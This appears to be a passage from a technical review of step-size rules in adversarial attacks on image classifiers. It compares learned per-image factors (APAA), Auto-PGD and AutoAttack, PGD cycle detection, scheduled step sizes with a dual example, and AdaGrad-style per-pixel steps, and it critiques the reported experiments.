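A ten-step attack has ten generators, one for each iteration, with the same layers but separate weights. Each generator reads the current image and its gradient and outputs one number, $\gamma_t$. The attack then takes the usual step:

$$\gamma_t = G_t(x_t,\, g_t), \qquad x_{t+1} = \Pi\big(x_t + \gamma_t\, g_t\big).$$

All pixels share the factor, and a momentum attack uses the running sum of gradients in place of $g_t$.

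Each generator has only about 86,000 weights, based on the layer sizes in the paper. None of the listed layers puts an upper limit on the output.

Training needs a collection of classifiers and repeats the following steps:

1. Pick a training image and, at random, two of the classifiers. One will supply the gradients (the gradient model) and the other will judge the result (the scoring model).
2. Compute the gradient of the gradient model's loss at the current image.
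3. Let the generator for this iteration choose a factor, and take the step.
4. Compute the scoring model's loss on the new image, and adjust the generator's weights in the direction that raises this loss.
5. Continue from the new image with the next generator.

After training, the generators are fixed, and the attack uses the gradient from all the training classifiers combined. The scoring model, which was a victim during training, is now one of the surrogates, so Yuan and colleagues rightly count success on it as white-box.

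In the printed algorithm, each generator learns from the loss immediately after its own step. The first generator therefore learns to choose the factor that would be best if the attack stopped after one iteration, which may be too large when nine more steps follow. *Model-Agnostic Meta-Attack* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2021) avoids this problem in a related method, MAMA. MAMA trains a recurrent network, which carries information from step to step, to choose the direction in which each pixel moves. Its training objective adds up the losses over all the iterations, so it also accounts for the later progress that an early step makes possible.

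### Why one classifier pushes the factor up

The effect of the training objective follows from how the scoring model's loss changes with the factor. If $g^x$ is the gradient that the attack uses for the step and $g^y$ is the scoring model's gradient at the new image, then

$$\frac{\partial J_y}{\partial \gamma} = \sum_{i \in F} g^y_i\, g^x_i,$$

where $F$ is the set of pixels that projection hasn't cut.

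With a single classifier, the gradient model and the scoring model are the same. For a short step, the two gradients are almost equal, so the sum is close to $\sum_i (g^x_i)^2$, which is positive, and training raises the factor. As the factor grows, more pixels reach the edge of the budget and drop out of the sum. The sum then shrinks, but training lowers the factor only if the loss starts to fall along the step.

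Nothing else in the objective limits the scaling factor. The objective does not penalize large perturbations, and the classification loss keeps rising after the model misclassifies the image, as long as the probability of the true class keeps falling.

A very large factor also defeats the purpose of APAA, because clipping then makes its update equivalent to that of a sign attack with steps of at least twice the budget.

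The sharp drop in transfer is harder to explain. Yuan and colleagues describe it only in words, so we don't know how large the factor was, how far transfer fell, or which victim models were affected. In the fixed-step experiments, long sign steps often transferred well to ordinary models and did worse mainly on adversarially trained ones. If the same holds here, the drop may have been largest on adversarially trained models.

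The use of a single surrogate may also have contributed to the failure. A generator trained with one classifier is part of an attack with one surrogate, and such attacks transfer less well than attacks with several, whatever the scaling factor. With the fixed factor, for instance, the dimmed-copies attack fooled an adversarially trained GoogLeNet on 64.7% of images with one surrogate and on 79.5% with four. The failure is clear evidence about the factor only if the comparison was with a fixed factor on the same single surrogate.

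### What a second classifier changes

When the scoring model is a different network, the sum $\sum g^y_i g^x_i$ measures how much the two models' gradients agree. Patterns that both models have learned increase it. Patterns specific to the gradient model contribute little on average, because the scoring model's gradient at those pixels is equally likely to be positive or negative.

For the two-pixel image with gradient $(0.8,\ 0.1)$, suppose the slope of the loss along the step falls by 0.05 for each unit of $\gamma$. If the model that gave this gradient also scores the result, the slope starts at $0.8^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.65$ and reaches zero at $\gamma = 13$. If a second model with gradient $(0.3,\ {-0.6})$ scores it, the slope starts at $0.24 - 0.06 = 0.18$ and reaches zero at $\gamma = 3.6$. The second model's loss peaks at a much smaller $\gamma$, so the generator learns a smaller factor.

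This depends on the second loss peaking at a factor that training can reach. If the loss kept rising at 0.18 per unit, training would still increase the factor, but more slowly. A second classifier therefore makes an extreme factor less likely but doesn't rule it out, and a scoring model very similar to the gradient model would give little protection.

*Meta Gradient Adversarial Attack* (2021) also holds back a model. It repeatedly draws several classifiers from a larger collection, attacks all but one of them together, and then uses the last as a simulated black-box victim. It does this to find gradient directions that work on both the classifiers attacked together and the one held back. The method changes the image directly instead of training a generator.

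MAMA splits its training models into two groups, and an update that helps against the first group must also help against the second. Yang, Dong and colleagues compared this with training on all the models together. On four defended CIFAR-10 models that neither version had trained on, the split version lowered accuracy by 0.04 to 0.07 percentage points more. These white-box attacks used the tested model's own gradients, so the result concerns how well a learned attack rule carries over to a new model, which is easier than transferring finished images. The result still suggests that holding models back for a second group can make very little difference when the training models are already varied.

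### Fixed and adaptive factors on CIFAR-10

Yuan and colleagues compared three versions of the dimmed-copies attack: the original with the sign, one with a fixed factor of 8 and one with the generators. The first test used ResNet-18 and an adversarially trained GoogLeNet as surrogates. The second added SENet-18 and an adversarially trained DenseNet-121. All three versions used the same surrogates, so the adaptive version had no advantage from extra models. The table gives transfer success in per cent and the mean change per pixel on a scale of 0 to 255, at a budget of 8.

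| Victim | Two surrogates: sign | Fixed | Adaptive | Four surrogates: sign | Fixed | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RegNet | 95.4 | 96.7 | 96.9 | 96.9 | 98.1 | 98.0 |
| SENet-18 | 97.3 | 98.5 | 98.7 | surrogate | surrogate | surrogate |
| DPN | 92.8 | 94.5 | 94.8 | 95.5 | 96.9 | 96.8 |
| ShakeShake | 95.5 | 96.9 | 97.3 | 97.1 | 98.2 | 98.4 |
| DenseNet-121, adversarially trained | 49.4 | 54.7 | 54.7 | surrogate | surrogate | surrogate |
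| ResNet-18, adversarially trained | 30.1 | 33.6 | 33.7 | 38.8 | 41.6 | 45.9 |
| k-WTA defence | 91.8 | 93.0 | 93.4 | 94.6 | 96.1 | 95.8 |
| Ensemble defence | 94.1 | 95.3 | 95.4 | 96.1 | 97.5 | 97.1 |
| Mean change | 5.789 | 5.158 | 5.151 | 5.891 | 5.202 | 4.896 |

(The k-WTA defence keeps only the strongest signals in a network's layers, and the ensemble defence combines several networks trained to differ from one another.)

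With two surrogates, the generators added between 0 and 0.4 percentage points on the unseen victims, with an average of 0.2. Replacing the sign with the fixed factor had already added an average of 2.1 points. A gain of 0.4 points is 40 of the 10,000 test images, and training a generator from a different random start might easily raise or lower the count by that many.

With four surrogates, choosing the factor for each image slightly lowered success on four of the six unseen victims and raised it by 0.2 points on ShakeShake. The only large change was on the adversarially trained ResNet-18, where success rose from 41.6% to 45.9%. Across the other five victims, success fell by an average of 0.1 points. White-box success never differed by more than 0.3 points between the two kinds of factor.

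The ordinary victims are a poor test of adaptation because the fixed factor already fooled them on 94.5% to 98.5% of images. The adversarially trained ResNet-18 left much more room for improvement, and the gain there was 4.3 points. However, the mean change also fell by 6%, from 5.202 to 4.896, and smaller changes often work better against defended victims. A fixed factor below 8 might therefore have produced some of the same gain. Running the attack with a fixed factor chosen to give a mean change of 4.9 would show how much.

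### The missing test: shuffled factors

The learned factors averaged 8.38 with two surrogates and 7.74 with four, close to the hand-tuned value of 8. They varied a lot, with standard deviations of 4.47 and 4.82. Yuan and colleagues take this variation as evidence that the generators adapt to each image.

But these figures pool all the iterations, and each iteration has its own generator, so the generators could have learned little more than a schedule. If the factor fell evenly from 15.4 at the first iteration to 1.4 at the tenth for every image, the mean would be 8.4 and the standard deviation 4.5, matching the figures for two surrogates.

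Varying the factor between images can also make perturbations smaller by itself. For example, suppose a total factor of 8 would move a pixel by exactly 8, the whole budget. If half the images get a factor of 4 and the other half 12, the pixel moves by 4 in the first half and by 8 in the second, where projection removes the excess. The average change drops from 8 to 6 although the average factor is still 8, whichever images get the larger factor. The smaller mean change with four surrogates is therefore weak evidence that the generators assigned small steps to the images where small steps are enough.

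Shuffling the factors between images would show whether matching them to images matters. The experimenter runs the adaptive attack once, records the ten factors for each image, and then repeats the attack with every image using another image's ten factors in their original order. The shuffled factors have the same average, spread and pattern over time. If the shuffled run does as well as the original, the match between factor and image contributes nothing. Giving all images the average factor for each iteration would then separate the effect of a learned schedule from that of random variation.

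The shuffle is informative only if the gradients are normalised first. Otherwise, the generator's advantage could come solely from correcting for gradient size, which a simple division can do without training.

Random variation is a serious alternative explanation, because it helps in adversarial training. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) studies catastrophic overfitting, in which a model trained on one-step attacks suddenly loses nearly all its accuracy against PGD while its accuracy against FGSM rises. The paper traces part of the problem to the fixed step size. One model with this failure, trained at a budget of 8/255, resisted FGSM steps of 6/255 but not 2/255.

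Their remedy draws a random step for every pixel, between zero and an upper limit. The limit does adapt, but only through a running average over batches of images:

$$\alpha^* = \min\Big(\alpha_{\max},\ \frac{\alpha_0}{1-v}\Big).$$

Here $\alpha_0$ is a base step size, and $v$ compares the slope of the loss at the end of a step with the slope at its start. If the slope falls to 80% of its initial value over a step of $\alpha_0$ and keeps falling by the same amount, it reaches zero after five such steps, and the formula gives $5\alpha_0$ (unless the cap is lower). No image has its own limit. Teymourian and colleagues report that training with this kind of variability consistently avoids the collapse. This result concerns training robust models and may not carry over to transfer attacks, but it shows that varied steps can be useful even when they aren't matched to individual images.

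### What adaptation saves and what it costs

The main benefit Yuan and colleagues claim for the generator is that it removes the manual search for a factor, and it does find values near 8 on its own. But it saves effort more than computation. Training took three to four epochs, or two to three hours on a GTX 1080 Ti, an older graphics card. Each epoch runs ten steps on 50,000 images, and each step needs one gradient from the gradient model and one from the scoring model, so three epochs take about 3 million gradient computations. Trying ten fixed factors on 10,000 images with two surrogates takes 2 million. Trying them on 1,000 images, which is often enough to find a rough value, takes 200,000.

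The fixed search is also easier to reuse. The same factor of 8 was used for all the attacks tested on CIFAR-10, whereas the generators are trained with a particular set of surrogate models. Each iteration also has its own generator, so going from ten steps to twenty requires ten more generators.

Training the generator safely requires more than one surrogate, but an attacker who has several can also add them to the attack. With the fixed factor, going from two surrogates to four raised success by an average of 3.1 points on the six victims that were unseen in both tests. The generators added 0.2 points with two surrogates and 0.6 with four, and the 0.6-point gain depends entirely on the adversarially trained ResNet-18.

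Yuan and colleagues tested the fixed factor on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but the adaptive one only on CIFAR-10. Their generator would need changes for larger images. Its first fully connected layer has 65,536 weights for a CIFAR-10 image of 32 by 32 pixels, but the same design would need 5.9 million for each iteration with an image of 299 by 299. Averaging the features over the image before that layer would solve the problem. It is an open question whether the adaptive factors would then work better than a fixed one on ImageNet.

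### Other rules that set the step for each image

Ada-FGSM is older than APAA and needs no trained generator. In *Adaptive iterative attack towards explainable adversarial robustness*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2020) lengthen its step at iterations where the gradient is larger, but keep the total noise under a fixed bound. They prove that this can strengthen the attack, and report higher success than with fixed steps on several ImageNet models. Tao and colleagues (2025) group it with APAA because both choose a single number per iteration for the whole image.

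A rough calculation shows why such a rule can work. A sign step of length $\alpha_t$ raises the loss by about $\alpha_t\|g_t\|_1$. If the gradient's L1 norm is 3 at one iteration and 1 at the next, two steps of 8 gain $24 + 8 = 32$, while steps of 12 and 4 gain $36 + 4 = 40$. A single step of 16 at the first iteration would gain 48. But that single step is FGSM, which usually does worse on the surrogate than an iterative attack, so the approximation justifies favouring large gradients only up to a point. The calculation also uses the surrogate's gradients, and a gradient that is large on the surrogate need not be large on a victim.

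In adversarial training, a well-known rule does the opposite. ATAS, from Huang, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size*, gives shorter steps to images with larger gradients:

$$\alpha = \frac{\gamma}{c + \sqrt{v}},$$

where $v$ is a running average of the image's squared gradient norm over the training epochs and $c$ keeps the step from becoming too long. When they trained a ResNet-18 with steps long enough to cause catastrophic overfitting, the loss became distorted first around the tenth of images with the largest gradients. Shortening the steps on such images prevented the collapse, even though the average step in one test was 10.8/255, longer than the fixed step of 8/255.

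The two rules are compatible because they have different goals. Ada-FGSM divides a limited distance among the iterations of an attack on one image to make the loss as high as possible. ATAS compares different images and uses a weaker attack on some of them because the model learns better that way. Success in adversarial training is therefore weak evidence that a rule will improve transfer.

The method most similar to the APAA generator is *LAS-AT* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2022). It also uses a neural network that takes each image as input, but this network sets the step size (1 to 6), the number of iterations (3 to 15) and even the budget (3 to 15). The network is rewarded mainly for raising the loss of the model in training, and also for keeping that model accurate on clean and attacked images. At first it selected budgets from the whole range, but by the late stages of training it selected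 almost only a few large ones.

Jia and colleagues attribute this drift to the model's growing robustness, which calls for stronger attacks. The drift also resembles APAA's failure with one classifier, since in both cases a network rewarded for raising the loss moved towards larger perturbations. The extra rewards and the changing model make it impossible to tell how much of the drift has the same cause.

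LAS-AT did better than a random search over the same settings. This comparison is closer to the control missing from APAA, but a random search doesn't preserve the average and spread of the learned settings, as shuffling them between images would. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, LAS-AT raised accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack from 53.15% to 54.29%. Without a shuffled run, it is unclear how much of that gain came from matching the settings to the image.

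## Changing the step size from one iteration to the next

A step size can also change during the attack on a single image. Most rules shorten it, because long steps are meant to find a promising region and short ones the point of highest loss within it. The best-known example is Auto-PGD, which *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced for white-box robustness tests. It halves the step size when too few steps have raised the loss. Researchers usually design schedules to improve transfer to other models instead.

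### How Auto-PGD sets its steps

The attacker chooses only the number of iterations. The first step is twice the budget, and each update after the first is

$$z_{t+1} = \Pi\big(x_t + \alpha_t\,\mathrm{sign}(g_t)\big), \qquad x_{t+1} = \Pi\big(x_t + 0.75\,(z_{t+1}-x_t) + 0.25\,(x_t - x_{t-1})\big).$$

The image moves three quarters of the way to where a PGD step would take it, plus a quarter of its previous movement. Unlike this momentum term, the one in MI-FGSM adds up gradients.

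The momentum matters most while the steps are still long. Plain PGD with such steps could only jump between the edges of a pixel's allowed range, but Auto-PGD can also reach values in between. Suppose the budget is 8 and a pixel starts at its original value, counted as 0. Auto-PGD's first update, made without momentum, takes it to 8. If the gradient then reverses, a plain PGD step would take the pixel to $-8$, but Auto-PGD moves it to $8 - 12 + 2 = -2$.

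At certain iterations, called checkpoints, the attack halves the step if either of two conditions holds:

1. The loss rose in fewer than 75% of the updates since the last checkpoint.
2. The attack did not halve the step at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far has not increased since then.

The second condition catches cycles that the first can miss. If the loss repeatedly goes from 1.0 to 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and back to 1.0, it rises in three of every four updates, which is just enough to satisfy the 75% rule, but it never exceeds 1.3.

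After halving the step, the attack continues from the image with the highest loss so far. In the earlier one-pixel example, steps of 1.6 made the pixel alternate between 3.2 and 4.8, around a peak at 4. Without momentum, halving the step to 0.8 would take the pixel from either value to the peak in one step.

### One hundred iterations at a budget of 8/255

Croce and Hein place the checkpoints at fixed fractions of the run. The first comes after 22% of the iterations, and each later gap is 3 percentage points shorter than the one before, down to a minimum of 6 points. The table lists the checkpoints for 100 iterations, with step sizes on the scale from 0 to 255.

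| Checkpoint | Updates since the last one | Rises in loss needed to pass condition 1 | Next step size if every checkpoint halves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 16 |
| 22 | 22 | 17 | 8 |
| 41 | 19 | 15 | 4 |
| 57 | 16 | 12 | 2 |
| 70 | 13 | 10 | 1 |
| 80 | 10 | 8 | 0.5 |
| 87 | 7 | 6 | 0.25 |
| 93 | 6 | 5 | 0.125 |
| 99 | 6 | 5 | no updates left |

The last column shows the step size falling as fast as it can. An image on which the loss keeps rising can keep a step size of 16 for longer, so two images in the same batch can have different step sizes at the same iteration.

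Even when Auto-PGD's step size falls as fast as possible, its steps add up to 626, or 78 times the budget. For PGD with 100 steps of a quarter of the budget, the total is 25 times the budget. Well over half of Auto-PGD's total comes before the first halving takes effect, when projection cuts off much of the movement.

The checkpoints depend on the total number of iterations. A 40-iteration run has its first checkpoint at iteration 9 and its last at iteration 40, so it differs from the first 40 iterations of a 100-iteration run. In Croce and Hein's tests, the loss rose more slowly in longer runs but ended higher. As with the default rule, an attacker has to choose the number of iterations before starting.

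### How much the adaptation gained on defended models

Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with fixed-step PGD on 43 models trained to resist attacks under an L-infinity limit. They ran PGD with and without momentum at step sizes of 0.1, 0.25 and 2 times the budget. Every attack had 100 iterations and five restarts. They measured robust accuracy, the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly after the attack, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack.

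With the usual cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD beat all six fixed-step versions on 32 of the 43 models. Average robust accuracy was 54.00% under Auto-PGD and 54.84% under the best single fixed-step version, which used momentum and steps of a quarter of the budget. Changing the loss had a larger effect, as average robust accuracy fell to 50.42% when the fixed-step attack instead maximised the score of the strongest wrong class minus that of the true class.

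The average gain is small, but the gain varies widely between models. The table shows robust accuracy in per cent for PGD without momentum and for Auto-PGD on five defended CIFAR-10 models.

| Defence | Step $\epsilon/10$ | Step $\epsilon/4$ | Step $2\epsilon$ | Auto-PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 44.93 | 44.83 | 46.46 | 44.56 |
| Restricted hidden features | 17.04 | 13.79 | 4.39 | 4.48 |
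| Jacobian regularisation | 1.89 | 1.89 | 9.67 | 1.90 |
| Diverse ensemble | 7.27 | 5.96 | 17.23 | 3.53 |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 69.63 | 69.10 | 61.03 | 67.77 |

On the standard adversarially trained model, a sensible fixed step does almost as well as Auto-PGD. In the next three rows, very long fixed steps work best on one model and badly on the other two, while Auto-PGD is close to the best fixed step or better on all three. The main benefit of adaptation is that a tester who doesn't know which kind of model is under test avoids an error of up to 14 percentage points.

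The last row is an exception. Croce and Hein found that Auto-PGD lost mainly on models where the extreme step of $2\epsilon$ was best, and they attribute this to gradient masking. They suggest that when the gradients are misleading, an attack that keeps jumping across the whole allowed range works like an informed random search. But even 61.03% was far too high an estimate of this model's accuracy under attack, since a combination of different attacks lowered it to 26.93%.

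No step size helps when the gradient is zero. On another defended model, all six fixed-step attacks and Auto-PGD gave the same robust accuracy, 78.94%, although stronger tests lowered it to 40.22%. The model's output scores were so far apart that the cross-entropy gradient rounded to zero for almost every pixel. The sign of zero is zero, so a step left those pixels unchanged. Dividing the scores by a constant, which doesn't change the model's decisions, made PGD much more effective.

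### AutoAttack and present-day tests

Croce and Hein therefore combined Auto-PGD with other attacks in a package called AutoAttack. It has four parts:

- Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss.
- Auto-PGD with a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the scores, aimed in turn at nine wrong classes.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that causes an error, also with nine target classes.
- Square Attack, a random search that needs no gradients and makes up to 5,000 queries.

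The first three attacks in AutoAttack use 100 iterations per run. AutoAttack succeeds on an image if any of its attacks fools the model. In the original tests, robust accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the designers had reported for 48 of the 49 defended models, and more than 10 percentage points lower for 13 of them.

AutoAttack has since become a standard test. RobustBench, a public ranking of defended models, uses it, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) treats accuracy under AutoAttack as the main measure of robustness. In *Less Is More?*, Melis, Scionis and colleagues also call it a standard but note that the contribution of each of its parts remains poorly understood. The package's release notes, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, describe automatic checks for models on which the standard version may be unsuitable or insufficient.

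Researchers often shorten the test to save computation. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out FAB, uses a quarter of the test images and cuts the attack steps from 100 to 40. Results from a shortened test can be compared with others in the same paper, but not directly with the RobustBench ranking.

Fixed-step PGD also remains common. *Fluently Lying* (2026) uses ten steps, each a quarter of the budget, for its main tests of object detectors and uses Auto-PGD only as a check. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) uses twenty steps of the same relative size, with three random restarts for its robustness measurements.

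### When a fixed step goes in circles

PGD with a fixed step can get stuck cycling through the same few images. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (Doldo, Everett and colleagues, 2025) found that this often happens when the attack fails, and used the cycling to end failed attacks early.

A two-pixel example shows how a cycle forms. Suppose the budget is 8, the step is 2, and the loss peaks where the first pixel has risen by 12 and the second by 1. Starting from no change, the perturbation goes through

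$$(2,2),\ (4,0),\ (6,2),\ (8,0),\ (8,2),\ (8,0),\ \ldots$$

The first pixel is stuck at the edge of the budget, short of the peak, while the second keeps overshooting its best value. From the fourth step on, the attack alternates between two images.

In plain PGD, the current image alone determines the next one, so if an image recurs exactly, the attack repeats the same sequence forever. Doldo and colleagues stop the attack as soon as the model makes a mistake, so none of the images in such a cycle has fooled the model, and further iterations can't succeed. They therefore store a short numerical fingerprint of every perturbation and also stop when one recurs.

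In tests on twelve defended models from RobustBench, with up to 1,000 iterations per image, cycle detection did not change robust accuracy on any model. On the ImageNet model ConvNeXt-L, it cut the total number of iterations over the test set by 91%, from 29.1 million to 2.7 million. The largest reduction was 96%. On two CIFAR-100 models the reduction was below 2%, because no cycle was detected within 1,000 iterations for most of the failed attacks.

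These savings come only from detecting cycles, because the ordinary PGD runs in the comparison also stopped once they had fooled the model. The savings are smaller in short tests. With a limit of 100 iterations, detection saved between 20% and 60% in several cases.

A cycle proves only that one PGD run will fail, and a different starting point or step size may still work. When Doldo and colleagues used the saved iterations to restart from random starting points, robust accuracy fell by at most 0.34 points. The guarantee also requires that the attack have no memory or randomness. With momentum, the next image depends on more than the current one, and random resizing can change the gradient even when the image is the same.

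Doldo and colleagues also claim that fixed-step PGD is often stronger than Auto-PGD, but their figures conflict with Croce and Hein's original ones. On the defended CIFAR-10 model Carmon2019, Doldo and colleagues report 69.35% robust accuracy under Auto-PGD and 62.02% under PGD. Croce and Hein measured 61.47% under Auto-PGD with the same budget, number of restarts and loss. The two papers' PGD results agree to within 0.2 points, so a fault in the newer Auto-PGD runs is more likely than a real weakness. Auto-PGD is weaker than PGD by 10 to 12 points on three other models, which may have the same cause. On the remaining three, the two attacks are within about a point of each other.

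### What a better white-box optimiser does for transfer

Auto-PGD's advantage over PGD doesn't clearly transfer to other models. Tao and colleagues included both attacks in their 2025 tests, which used ResNet-34 as the surrogate, a budget of 8 and ten iterations. The table gives success rates in per cent on 1,000 images. The average covers seven victim models, two of them adversarially trained.

| Attack | White-box | Inception v3 | DenseNet-121 | Average of seven victims |
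|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 98.7 | 20.5 | 20.6 | 13.0 |
| I-FGSM | 99.6 | 20.6 | 24.9 | 13.9 |
| Auto-PGD | 99.6 | 20.8 | 22.2 | 13.2 |
| AutoAttack | 99.6 | 20.7 | 21.5 | 12.8 |
| MI-FGSM | 100.0 | 36.8 | 47.2 | 27.0 |

Auto-PGD fooled Inception v3 on only three more images out of 1,000 than PGD did, which is not a meaningful difference, but it had little room to improve white-box success. MI-FGSM doubled the transfer rate by changing the direction of the steps.

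The comparison may not have used Auto-PGD as Croce and Hein intended. Tao and colleagues write that they kept each algorithm's standard settings, but also that they set the step size to a tenth of the budget for all of them. If that applied to Auto-PGD, its first step was a twentieth of the intended size. Ten such steps add up to exactly the budget, so any halving would prevent every pixel from reaching the limit of the allowed change. Even with the right first step, ten iterations leave little time to adapt the step size, since the first checkpoint comes at iteration 3.

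AutoAttack did clearly worse than I-FGSM in 2026 tests by Tao and colleagues, which used ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a budget of 16. On Inception v3, it succeeded on 13.9% of images, compared with 18.5% for I-FGSM. It also had a lower success rate on the other five victim models, and averaged 16.8% compared with I-FGSM's 20.4%.

This doesn't show that adaptive steps harm transfer, because the attacks may return different kinds of image. A white-box test only checks whether the model erred, so any misclassified image counts as a success. Transfer depends on how far the image is past the surrogate's decision boundary and how much of the perturbation budget it uses.

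I-FGSM returns its last image. Auto-PGD, in Croce and Hein's algorithm, returns the image with the highest loss, and *Towards Trustworthy Wi-Fi CSI-based Sensing* (2025) describes its version the same way. FAB returns an image on or very near the decision boundary. Croce and Hein consider such images so fragile that they left FAB out of their tests on models with random components. AutoAttack combines all these attacks, so the images it returns depend on which attack fooled the model and which image the software kept.

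Stopping at the first error can also leave much of the budget unused. In Doldo and colleagues' tests, the typical image that fooled the model needed only two or three steps, each a quarter of the budget, so none of its pixels had moved by more than three quarters of the budget. Stopping early works well for counting errors quickly, but poorly for making images meant to fool other models.

Older results support the view that it matters which image an attack returns. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) tested transfer between 18 ImageNet models. FGSM transferred best, followed by I-FGSM, then EAD-L1 and C&W, which search for a small perturbation instead of using up a fixed budget. Raising EAD's confidence setting, which requires the surrogate to misclassify the image by a larger margin, improved its transfer.

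Tao and colleagues' measurements are consistent with this. In the 2025 tests, they measured how visible the changes were with the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the features a neural network extracts from two sets of images. AutoAttack had the lowest value, 10.1, followed by Auto-PGD at 10.5 and I-FGSM at 11.7. AutoAttack and Auto-PGD may have transferred less well than I-FGSM partly because they changed the images less. Saving the first misclassified image, the highest-loss image and the last image from the same Auto-PGD run, and testing all three on the victim models, would separate the effect of the step sizes from the effect of which image the attack returns.

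### Decreasing schedules

In *Improving Adversarial Transferability with Scheduled Step Size and Dual Example*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023) aimed to improve transfer rather than white-box strength. (A different group varied the step size and the number of iterations separately.) With ResNet-18 as the surrogate and a budget of 16, they found that FGSM transferred better than I-FGSM with four or five iterations. They concluded that gradients computed near the clean image transfer better than those computed further away, but their default step also became shorter as the number of iterations increased.

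To give early gradients more weight, they tried four schedules of decreasing step sizes, each scaled so that the steps added up to the budget. The table shows the steps for a ten-step attack with a budget of 16, calculated from their formulas, and the average gain in transfer success they reported. The column before the gain shows the root-mean-square change each schedule would produce if the gradient's sign at each step were an independent coin toss.

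| Schedule | First step | Fifth step | Last step | Change with random signs | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 5.1 | – |
| Logarithmic | 2.44 | 1.90 | 0 | 5.6 | 2.66 |
| Linear | 2.91 | 1.75 | 0.29 | 5.7 | 2.75 |
| Squared | 4.16 | 1.50 | 0.04 | 6.6 | 2.98 |
| Exponential | 10.11 | 0.19 | 0.001 | 10.9 | 2.72 |

All four helped a little, but none reached the transfer success of FGSM or of I-FGSM run for only a few iterations. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the tiny last steps, which make little use of the final gradients.

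The gains from the exponential and logarithmic schedules differ by only 0.06 points, which is hard to reconcile with the original idea that early gradients matter most. In the exponential schedule, the first step is longer than all the others together, so the gradient at the clean image alone determines whether each pixel ends up lighter or darker. If the idea were right, this schedule should have done far better than the logarithmic one, which is nearly flat for most of the attack.

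Uneven steps also enlarge the perturbation when the gradient signs keep changing, because short steps can't fully cancel long ones. This happens whether the long steps come first or last, so a gain from a schedule doesn't prove that the order of the steps matters. Reversing the ten step sizes would test the order without changing the total step length.

### Increasing steps and a second image

Zhang and colleagues then reversed the schedule, so that the steps grow from one iteration to the next. Short early steps keep the image near the clean one for longer, so the attack can collect more gradients there. But an increasing schedule used alone gives most weight to the late gradients, which they wanted to avoid. They solved this with a second image, which they call the dual example.

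The first image, the decoy, follows an ordinary sign attack with increasing steps and supplies all the gradients. The second image takes steps of the same length, but uses the sign of the average of all the gradients so far:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \alpha_t\,\mathrm{sign}(g_t), \qquad m_{t+1} = \frac{t\,m_t + g_t}{t+1}, \qquad x^{dual}_{t+1} = x^{dual}_t + \alpha_t\,\mathrm{sign}(m_{t+1}).$$

Here $t$ starts at 0, and $g_t$ is the gradient at the decoy. Like I-FGSM, the attack needs only one gradient per iteration. The printed algorithm labels the schedule "decreasing" and updates the counter as $t+t$, which would keep it at 0. An implementation should use increasing steps and $t+1$ instead.

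In a rough calculation that ignores the sign and makes each step proportional to the average gradient, linearly increasing steps from 0.29 to 2.91 give the first gradient a total weight of 2.91, the second 2.62 and the last 0.29, the same weights as in the linearly decreasing schedule. But after five iterations the decoy has moved by at most 4.4, while an image following the decreasing schedule could have moved by 11.6. The method therefore still gives early gradients the most weight, but computes them closer to the clean image.

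The averaging is also very similar to momentum. The sign of an average is the sign of the sum, so the second image moves in nearly the same direction as in MI-FGSM with a decay factor of 1. However, MI-FGSM normalises each gradient before adding it and computes the gradient at the image it is changing. Much of the improvement over I-FGSM should therefore come from accumulating gradients, which MI-FGSM already does.

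The reported gains fit this. With a single surrogate, the full method raised the average success of I-FGSM by 19.4 points, to 92.5%. Zhang and colleagues report minimum gains of 15.7 points for I-FGSM but only 5.5 for MI-FGSM. When they attacked five models together and tested the images on a sixth, the average gains were 16.2 points for I-FGSM and 3.0 for MI-FGSM, although MI-FGSM was already above 95%, which left little room to improve. But on defended models the gain over MI-FGSM averaged 20.3 points, so the method probably adds something beyond ordinary momentum there.

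An ablation, a test that adds or removes one component at a time, compared plain I-FGSM, I-FGSM with only the second image, I-FGSM with only the schedule, and the full method. Zhang and colleagues describe the results in words, writing that the second image improved transfer at a constant step size and that the schedule alone slightly reduced white-box success but significantly improved transfer. Their description doesn't establish how much the schedule adds when the second image is already used.

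The comparison of increasing schedules suggests that increasing the step size may not add much. The logarithmic schedule, which is the closest of the four to a constant step, did best, and the exponential one did worst. Changing the base of the logarithm made little difference. The exponential schedule keeps the decoy within 0.8 of the clean image for the first seven of ten iterations, so it should have done best if the gradients nearest the clean image were the most useful. The attack seems to work better with gradients from a wider range of points, which a second image with a constant step of 1.6 would also provide.

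## Giving every pixel its own step size

Schedules change the step size for all pixels at once. But the gradient at one pixel may keep its direction throughout an attack while the gradient at its neighbour reverses repeatedly, and one step size can't suit both. Several attacks therefore compute a separate step size for each pixel from that pixel's past gradients. Their published gains in transfer range from less than one percentage point to more than 25, and depend heavily on how long the steps are.

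### Dividing by a pixel's past gradients

Most of these attacks build on AdaGrad. Counting iterations from 1, AdaGrad moves pixel $i$ as follows:

$$x_{t+1,i} = \Pi\left(x_{t,i} + \alpha\,\frac{g_{t,i}}{\sqrt{g_{1,i}^2 + \dots + g_{t,i}^2}}\right).$$

The sum includes the current gradient, so no pixel moves by more than the base step $\alpha$ in one iteration. If a pixel's gradient keeps the same size, its steps shrink from $\alpha$ to $0.71\alpha$, $0.58\alpha$ and so on, and the first ten add up to $5.0\alpha$. If the gradient suddenly becomes much larger, the new value dominates the sum and the pixel moves by almost $\alpha$ again.

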